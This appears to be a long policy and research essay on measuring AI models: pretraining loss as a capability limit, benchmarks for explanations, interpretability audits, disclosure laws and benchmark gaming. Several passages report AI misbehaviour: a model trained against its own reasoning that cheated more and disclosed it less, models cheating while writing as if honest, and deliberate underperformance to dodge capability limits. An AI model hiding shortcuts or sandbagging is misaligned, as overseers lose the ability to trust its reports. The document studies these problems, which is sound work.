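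The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Longer tokens usually have a higher loss per token, so uncorrected figures would understate progress after GPT-4.

Measuring loss per character doesn't make results comparable when the texts differ. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, and a developer's models may be better at predicting code written in the style of its own programmers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic measured it on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

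A fair comparison would test every developer's model on the same unseen text and calculate a score per character. Ivanov's study comes close, since it corrects for differences between tokenizers and uses texts written after all the models' training data ended. But Ivanov could download the models, whereas leading developers normally release only the finished product. To test their models, a neutral tester would need access to the base model, which is the network after pretraining.

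### The proposal to use loss as a limit

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone. On November 30, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

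Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ." They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't propose a number, an enforcer or a penalty. They argue that the rules have to be shared because careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and report that OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

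Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on pretraining loss would account for better methods that let developers train stronger models with the same compute. Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Cotra, speaking about OpenAI's disclosure, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

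But log-perplexity doesn't compare models with people. Developers couldn't tell from a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code how far a model exceeds people at persuasion or research. They would have to establish that with other tests before they could choose a limit "relative to people."

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, developers can manipulate it, and a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

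Some of the evidence for the first problem comes from OpenAI's own figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

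A rule against pretraining losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

To estimate how much a limit would slow progress, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models, predicting each one's score on Epoch's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Progress under a limit would therefore continue at about 52% of its usual speed (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect, and doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models. A company that couldn't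 improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

That redirected effort is the third problem Kaplan raises. Companies might train smaller base models and then apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which in some experiments made a model focus more on what its grader rewards. They could also keep looking for better training methods while the limit held, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, and then improve quickly once it was raised.

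Kaplan would replace the single number with a capability index such as Epoch's, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check the results. The index would catch models like o3, but a developer could try to stay under a limit on benchmark scores by having a model deliberately fail some questions.

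### Proper scores don't stop deliberate failure

A strictly proper score encourages honesty only in someone who wants to score well. A developer trying to stay under a capability limit has a reason to score badly, and any model can be made to predict less accurately than it is able to.

A developer could halve every probability a model reports and give the other half to a token that never appears. This would add the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, to the model's loss, so a loss of 0.76 would become 1.45 and the model would look weaker than GPT-3.5. One line of code could restore the original probabilities after the test. Ivanov gives a simpler example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable despite its infinite perplexity.

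An auditor with access to the model would notice tricks this crude. Choices about training data are harder to police, since a developer might have good commercial reasons to train on less of whatever the test contains. If there were a public leaderboard for the lowest loss, developers would instead train on more text that resembled the test.

### Better predictors as raw material for agents

OpenAI measured how well its models predicted text long before it published these figures. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5* describes how OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on held-out internal code, because models had often seen public benchmark questions in training. This weakens the claim that prediction goes unmeasured. It also counts against the broadest version of premise 1, since a laboratory invested heavily in better prediction without a public ranking for it.

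But a private measure helps only the laboratory that has it. LawZero, for example, couldn't have used OpenAI's internal figures to show a funder how its own system compared. Log-perplexity on code also wouldn't be a good test of the Predictor, because a model could be excellent at guessing a programmer's next token but poor at estimating whether a command will cause harm.

Laboratories also use better prediction to build better agents. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. Lower loss therefore usually leads to a better agent. Laboratories may invest heavily in prediction for this reason, even if they invest very little in systems that only predict.

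A limit on loss could even put non-agentic designs at a disadvantage. A company at the limit could keep improving its agents through reinforcement learning, while a developer of a pure predictor would have ruled out that method. Regulators could exempt systems that only predict, on the grounds that they are less dangerous. But someone could use an exempted network to build a stronger agent, so the exemption would also have to prevent anyone from training the network further.

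## Benchmarks for explanation

A low pretraining loss shows that a model predicts text well, but it doesn't explain any of the predictions. LawZero's design includes the Explainer to supply those reasons. Ranking systems by how well they explain requires deciding what they should explain. A chess grandmaster may explain a position very well without knowing how the right move came to mind, and neither skill at explaining positions nor insight into one's own thinking would help in explaining another player's brain.

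| What the system explains | Example | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The law behind an unfamiliar force | Whether the law predicts new cases and names the right mechanism |
| Its own answer | Why it rejected a loan application | Whether a reader can predict its other answers |
| Another model's internal workings | What a pattern of activity inside the model represents | Whether the explanation helps an auditor find a known flaw |

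### Recovering the laws of an invented world

A language model can explain gravity by repeating a textbook. To avoid this, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds whose physics mostly differs from ours. Some contain invisible particles, and in one the force periodically reverses direction.

The system under test chooses where to place particles, how fast to launch them and when to measure them. A simulator returns their paths with random noise added. After a limited number of rounds (16 in the published examples), the system submits a law, written as a short program, and an explanation in words. Software runs the program on new particles and measures its prediction error. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts. An attempt passes if the prediction error is below 10% of the variance in the particles' positions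 and the explanation scores at least 9.

| Model | Typical prediction error | Average explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 5.9 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 6.1 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 3.3 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Claude. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. But the comparison between the two models is weak evidence for this, because the difference between their explanation scores is within the margin of error and the gap after five attempts is only 11 worlds to 8.

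Individual runs show more clearly that accurate predictions can come from a wrong law. In one world, gravity weakens unusually slowly with distance. Qwen3.5 proposed an ordinary inverse-square law and easily passed the prediction test, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, but its explanation scored only 5.

Two laws can make nearly the same predictions over the range that has been tested and very different ones outside it. Suppose the true force at distance r is the inverse-square force multiplied by e^(−r/100). At a distance of 5, an ordinary inverse-square law overstates the force by only 5%, which noisy measurements could easily hide. At a distance of 200, it predicts more than seven times the true force. The inverse-square law would still score very well on a test that kept all particles within 5 units of each other.

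Something similar happened in the world where the force reverses. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured particles over long periods, detected oscillations in their speeds and found the right law. In another, it measured over shorter and shorter periods, during which the force hardly changed, and confidently submitted a law with a constant force.

Harder prediction tests, with distant particles and long durations, would reveal both mistakes, but the designers have to think of the right test in advance. An explanation in words helps because a person can use it to identify the assumptions behind the law, and so where it might fail.

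The main weakness of *DiscoverPhysics* is that the explanation score depends on a single AI judge from the same company as the top-ranked model. But the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Claude's when both had two, four or eight rounds, which is some evidence against simple favoritism.

A second benchmark, CausalGame, tests whether systems can tell causes from correlations. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) describes how a system designs drones, sends small batches into hostile territory and studies the ones that return. A working antenna attracts the enemy, so the best design leaves it unprotected. But armoring the antenna looks sensible, because the drones that return tend to have damaged ones. The system submits a final design and a report on its reasoning, and the benchmark tests the design on 1,000 drones.

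Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 30 models, with drones that survived 68.0% of the time. Winning requires 75%, and the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Some runs did fairly well by luck, and their reports missed the mechanism. Even the five models with the best reports scored near the bottom on causal reasoning, though near the top on experimental design and use of data.

Models' results on CausalGame correlated only weakly (below 0.35) with their results on SWE-bench. All the models scored between 59% and 68%, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But the scores aren't just noise, since models' results with and without an agent loop correlated at 0.65. The weak correlation with SWE-bench supports the worry that a laboratory could rise on coding leaderboards without its models getting much better at finding causes.

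Both benchmarks partly reward choosing good experiments, which favors agents. *DiscoverPhysics* has a mode that picks the experiments at random, much like a forecasting track with fixed evidence. The two leading models did worse in this mode, while open models did about equally well in both modes. A leaderboard based on random experiments would be fairer to systems that only interpret data.

### Explaining an answer

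Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a system's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader sees a question and the explanation, then predicts the system's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the answer, then predicts the system's answer to a slightly different question. The counterfactual version is usually more informative, because an explanation can give away the original answer without revealing anything about how the system reached it.

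An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer. For example, if a system rejects every loan applicant from one district because of where they live, whatever their income, a faithful explanation would name the district as the reason.

| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | 45 rejected | 5 rejected |
| Lives elsewhere | 5 approved | 45 approved |

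The system's explanation is that it rejects people because their income is too low. A reader who believes this predicts 90 of the 100 decisions correctly, compared with about 50 by guessing. The explanation is false, but it scores very well by this measure.

To test faithfulness, an evaluator could take 20 of the rejected low-income applications from the district, raise only the income, and run them again. A reader told that low income was the reason for rejection expects 20 approvals, but the system rejects all 20. Simulatability can therefore reveal an unfaithful explanation, but only if the test cases vary the stated reason independently of the real one.

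To measure what an explanation adds, readers have to predict the model's behavior both with and without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with people and AI judges. If readers already get 95% right without an explanation, even a perfect one can add only five points. One solution is to divide the gain by the room for improvement. In the loan example, that is 40 out of a possible 50 points, or 80%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a normalized measure meant to stay informative as models improve. It finds that every tested model's explanations helped another model predict the tested model's behavior. The explanations also contained information about the tested model that an outside observer couldn't get.

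*Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds less encouraging results for unusual behavior and mistakes. Five AI readers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help the readers. After the Qwen models were trained to explain their behavior, their explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

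The two results may differ because routine decisions are easier to explain than odd ones, which matter more for safety. The effect of training is also a problem for a leaderboard, because the training would have raised scores if the reader was weak and lowered them if the reader was strong.

The main weakness of using AI readers is that they can bypass the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns of this in its full title. Two models trained on similar text often give similar answers, so a reader can predict the other model's answers well by giving its own. A low gain might then mean that the explanation was bad, or only that the reader could predict the answers without it.

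### Explaining another model's internal workings

As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results in long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe these numbers in words. A second network tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and a closer reconstruction gets a higher score.

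This score takes little computation, but the description only has to be useful to the second network, so the two networks could in principle develop a code that means something different to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, but found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. The descriptions could reveal, for example, what the model had inferred about a user's occupation.

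A good reconstruction score can also hide a large drop in the model's performance. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) examined sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool that breaks activations into separate features. Replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the tool's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers reported this damage on a scale that made it look small.

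An auditing benchmark avoids some of these problems because the researchers know the right answer. They train a model to misbehave, and an AI auditor has to work out what is wrong with it. Auditors that could read the descriptions of activations did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the misbehaving model's training data. The main weakness is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. An auditor also needs only a few good clues, so a high score doesn't show that most of the descriptions are correct.

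A benchmark for complete explanations would be harder to build, since nobody has a complete explanation of a large model to use as an answer key. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That proved difficult, and translating activations into words proved more practical. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

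Lindsey also describes a more urgent need for partial explanations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Investigators of recent incidents had to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

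Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding a model's individual parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can help auditors discover hidden behavior. Understanding most neurons still falls far short of explaining how billions of connections produce an answer. An auditing benchmark could test both approaches, because it scores what the auditor finds rather than how the auditor finds it.

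### What happens when training targets the explanation

Google accidentally trained a model's explanations directly when, in a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

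If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the finding as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

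Less direct pressure may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that penalized open models for drifting too far from their original behavior. With this penalty, a model learned to cheat while writing as if it were honestly solving the problem, possibly because honest-sounding text was closer to what the original model would have written.

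A leaderboard that rewarded reasoning free of suspicious content would have ranked Google's model higher after the penalty than before it, although the model was cheating more and disclosing it less. Developers would have a reason to train models to produce cleaner-looking reasoning, as they already train for coding benchmarks. A safer leaderboard would grade a separate explanation, written after the answer, and leave the working reasoning out of the score. Even then, training the model to write better explanations might affect its reasoning, since the same network produces both.

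### Scoring by an outside reader's predictions

Scoring explanations by how well they help a reader predict failures would reverse the incentive to hide shortcuts. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 100 programs, all of which pass the visible tests but fail on new inputs. A reader who sees only the explanations has to predict which programs will fail. The reader gets 89 predictions right if the model leaves out 11 shortcuts, but only 64 if it leaves out 36. The model would therefore lose points for leaving out shortcuts, even though doing so made its reasoning look cleaner. The reader could also give probabilities, which the benchmark could grade with a proper scoring rule.

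This method can't catch exceptions that the test cases don't include. If a model behaves as explained except in one situation out of 10,000, a test with 500 random cases has only about a 5% chance of including an exception. The method also doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones, as the loan example shows, so evaluators would still need to change one factor at a time.

A model could also improve its score by becoming easier to predict instead of more candid. A model that refused every request would be perfectly predictable but useless, so a leaderboard would also have to show how well each model did the underlying tasks. If developers trained on the reactions of AI readers, the explanations might come to work well for those readers but be of little use to people. Using several readers, including people and some AI models that developers can't train against, would make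 this harder.

A benchmark could also rank the readers by giving them all the same explanations and asking for the probability of each behavior. LawZero's Predictor might work better as a reader than as an explainer, since predicting what another model will do requires only a probability. Making such predictions is also close to what a guardrail has to do before it lets an agent act.

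## Getting non-agentic and safety measurements into headline reports

Developers decide what goes into their headline reports, usually after seeing the scores. They don't need outside approval, and their selection can change from one release to the next. OpenAI, for example, reported a Coding Agent Index result in September 2026 but not in its November charts. Anyone who wants a calibration score or a guardrail test in a headline report therefore has to give developers a reason to include it.

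### What has moved developers so far

One way to get a measurement into headline reports is to build a benchmark that is cheap to run and easy to understand. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, reported it in a main table two months later. Grading was automatic, and the result was a single percentage with plenty of room to rise.

Developers may still omit a measure that is easy to report. They leave out the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, though reporting it takes no extra work. The early results were so poor that no company stood to gain by being the first to advertise its own. A measure like this is more likely to spread once one company has a clear lead. Google may now have one on hallucination rate, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the Omniscience test is far below its main rivals'.

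Outside evaluators can publish a number whether or not the developer likes it. Artificial Analysis reported GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate the month the model came out, although OpenAI left hallucination out of its own charts. But evaluators can do this only for products they can access. They need the company's cooperation to measure a base model's loss or audit the company's internal safeguards.

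Large buyers can require everyone to answer the same questions. DARPA did this for speech recognition in the 1980s by tying grants to a shared test. Accessibility is a closer precedent for commercial products. US federal agencies have to buy technology that disabled people can use, and since 2001 vendors have filled in a standard form that lists the requirements one by one. Because vendors assess their own products, some answers are probably generous, but they can't easily skip awkward questions. A bank buying agents could ask every bidder how many harmful actions its guardrail stops, and how many harmless ones it blocks, on the same set of cases.

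Developers could also agree among themselves on a common test. Anthropic released its pretraining loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI's, so disclosure can evidently spread without a formal agreement. But the two curves aren't directly comparable, and setting a common test does require an agreement.

### How the weights in an index pick the winner

A composite index can put a new measurement in front of readers without any developer's consent. The Intelligence Index already does this with the hallucination rate, which counts for 5% of the index. The effect of such an addition depends on its weight.

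Suppose system A scores 80 on agent tasks and 55 on calibrated prediction, while system B scores 70 and 75. If agent tasks have weight w and prediction has the rest, then

A's index = 80w + 55(1 − w) = 55 + 25w

B's index = 70w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 5w

A is ahead only when 30w is greater than 20, which means that agent tasks must carry more than two-thirds of the weight.

| Weight on agent tasks | A | B | Leader |
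|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5 | 72.5 | B |
| 66.7% | 71.7 | 71.7 | Tie |
| 80% | 75 | 71 | A |
| 95% | 78.75 | 70.25 | A |

With prediction at 5%, B's 20-point advantage in prediction adds only one point to its index.

A component's scale affects the ranking as much as its weight does. Suppose the publisher reports prediction on a compressed scale, so the same two systems score 65 and 67. A now leads whenever agent tasks have more than one-sixth of the weight. An index could therefore give prediction half the weight and still rank systems almost entirely by their agent scores. Publishers can reduce this problem by rescaling the components so that each has a similar spread between systems, and by showing the components next to the total.

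### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites by the time they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, serious crime by an unsupervised model, or loss of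 control.

The developer chooses the tests and describes its approach in its own framework. It can meet the reporting duty by putting the required information in a system card. The law therefore ensures that the long technical document covers these risks, but it sets no requirements for the headline report.

One clause prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it presumably applies to announcements as well as system cards. But leaving out a poor calibration score doesn't by itself amount to such a statement.

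New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same reporting duties and the same system card clause. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, and give the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That authority may be the most likely legal route to a standard summary table, since the regulator might be able to specify one without a new statute.

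Both states' laws may leave out many of the models people use. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 threshold, according to the company's figures. Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Anthropic's figures do too, neither law requires a transparency report for those models.

The European Union requires more documentation but makes less of it public. Under Annex XI of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must document their evaluation strategies and results. According to European Commission guidance, they give this documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities. They only have to publish a summary of the training content.

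Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a full Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim report first. They also keep detailed records of their evaluations, which the AI Office can request. They publish a summarized report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code only recommends publishing the documentation covered in its other sections.

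The code's examples of what belongs in a Model Report include a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. Under the code, a regulator would learn of a change like the one OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, but a customer comparing tables could still miss it.

None of these rules names a calibration, forecasting or explanation benchmark, and none dictates what a company puts at the top of an announcement.

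### The "Safetywashing" criterion

Even in a headline report, a safety score would give buyers little new information if it simply rose with general capability, which the rest of the table already shows. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, and proposes a way to check for it.

The researchers started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the orders are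 identical and around zero if they are unrelated.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with them is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had low or negative correlations. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −66.8%. It is useful to report because a buyer who looked only at capability would expect more capable models to be less sycophantic.

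For calibration, the result depended on the metric. Here the comparison was with accuracy on the same questions.

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy, language models | Correlation with accuracy, image models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

RMS calibration error resembles expected calibration error, but it is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. In a simpler version of Murphy's decomposition, the Brier score is the square of this error plus a refinement term, which shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

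Suppose one model gets 90% of its answers right and always claims to be certain. Another gets 60% right and always says 60%.

| | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, always certain | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 points |
| 60% right, says 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 points |

The overconfident model has a much better Brier score because differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models.

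The 20.1% correlation is based on 26 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −20% to 55%. Even the top of that range is far below the Brier score's 95.5%.

A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Good calibration, for example, doesn't by itself make forecasts useful. A system like LawZero's Predictor is also meant to be accurate, so its Brier score on a forecasting test should improve with ability. The correlation criterion is a reason to keep the Brier score out of a column labeled "safety," but not out of the headline report.

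### Later evidence on what safety scores measure

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior agreed more closely with capability tests than with one another, which largely supports the earlier finding. The clearest exceptions were tests of refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) and over-refusal (whether it also declines harmless ones). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

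The two studies partly disagree about bias, which Ren and colleagues had found to be mostly separate from capability. Some of the disagreement may come from which part of a benchmark researchers use. One question in the style of the bias benchmark BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Here developers did adopt a clear safety number that is easy to produce, but it seems to measure reasoning more than bias.

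Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by an AI judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject. A safety test may therefore seem to measure something other than capability partly because of how it is graded. Comparing a new test with capability tests graded the same way would help rule this out.

Other studies show that separate safety measurements are possible. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models misuse dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the *Safetywashing* data and code to choose nine benchmarks, including RMS calibration error. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of the nine also had very little correlation with each other. A single "safety" column would therefore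 have to average measures, many of which are barely correlated.

### Gaming and hidden trade-offs

Developers will try to raise any number that gets into the headline, and sometimes they can do it without skill. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether stored records of agents' actions are unsafe. This is close to the fixed-record test that would suit a guardrail predictor, and a system without tools could take it.

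R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. As a guardrail, this program would block every action an agent proposed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

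This kind of gaming is easy to anticipate. Before adopting a metric, a publisher can work out what an entrant could score with the least effort and print that number beside the results. For a forecasting leaderboard, this is the score from copying the market price. Guarding against a developer that trains on material resembling the test is much harder, so the test needs fresh or secret cases.

In the same audit, three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in quite different orders, so a single score can leave out a lot. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm but had the worst result on R-Judge, where it recognized only 4% of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its score doesn't separate refusing the task from failing at it, so a model may look safe partly because it is weak.

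Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off strongly when they compared seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 (+0.02). They recommend reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. Reporting opposed measures together, such as harms prevented and false alarms, would also help, because a system that blocks everything would score badly on false alarms.

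### Developers' choice of favorable tests

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish, without gaming any benchmark. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the developer runs both on 20 benchmarks. Random error gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the ten most favorable results, they will show an average gain of about 1.5 points, even though every published number is accurate.

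Guidance on how to use a benchmark doesn't stop this. Ren and colleagues note that BBQ includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, which test for bias. Google DeepMind nonetheless reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues conclude that a popular metric has to control for capability in its design, because people will ignore the instructions that come with it.

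### Three reporting formats compared

A track without tools would give every system the same evidence and accept only probabilities or judgments. A calibration column beside each accuracy score would show how well the model's stated confidence matched its results. A developer naming scores in advance would list its benchmarks before testing the final model and then publish all the scores.

| Format | Who could start it | Effect on non-agentic designs | Main weakness |
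|---|---|---|---|
| Track without tools | A leaderboard or a funder | They can compete directly | Buyers may care more about results with tools |
| Calibration column | An index or a large buyer | Small, unless a predictor supplies the confidence | Easy to satisfy with uninformative answers |
| Scores named in advance | Developers, or a regulator with the authority | None directly | Developers can still name favorable tests |

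The calibration column could also cover agent tasks. An agent that has written a patch would state the probability that the patch will pass before the grader runs. This would take very little extra computation, and readers could see how well the agent's estimates identify work that needs checking. Developers would then have a reason to add a good predictor to their agents, because its benefit would appear in the reported results for the first time. The column should always appear next to accuracy, since an agent can be well calibrated and still give wrong answers.

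Naming scores in advance would remove most of the 1.5-point illusion in the example, because the company would have to choose its ten benchmarks before seeing the errors. It could still pick tests that suit its model. Requiring developers to report each benchmark for one more release after announcing its retirement would make bad results harder to hide, while still letting companies drop tests that are too easy or flawed.

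The calibration column and the advance list would mostly make reports about agents more honest. Only the track without tools would give purely predictive systems their own ranking. It also needs the least cooperation from the large developers, since an organizer could run it with commercially available models and invite LawZero to enter. Getting the developers to include the results in their own headlines would be harder, and probably wouldn't happen until a developer won.
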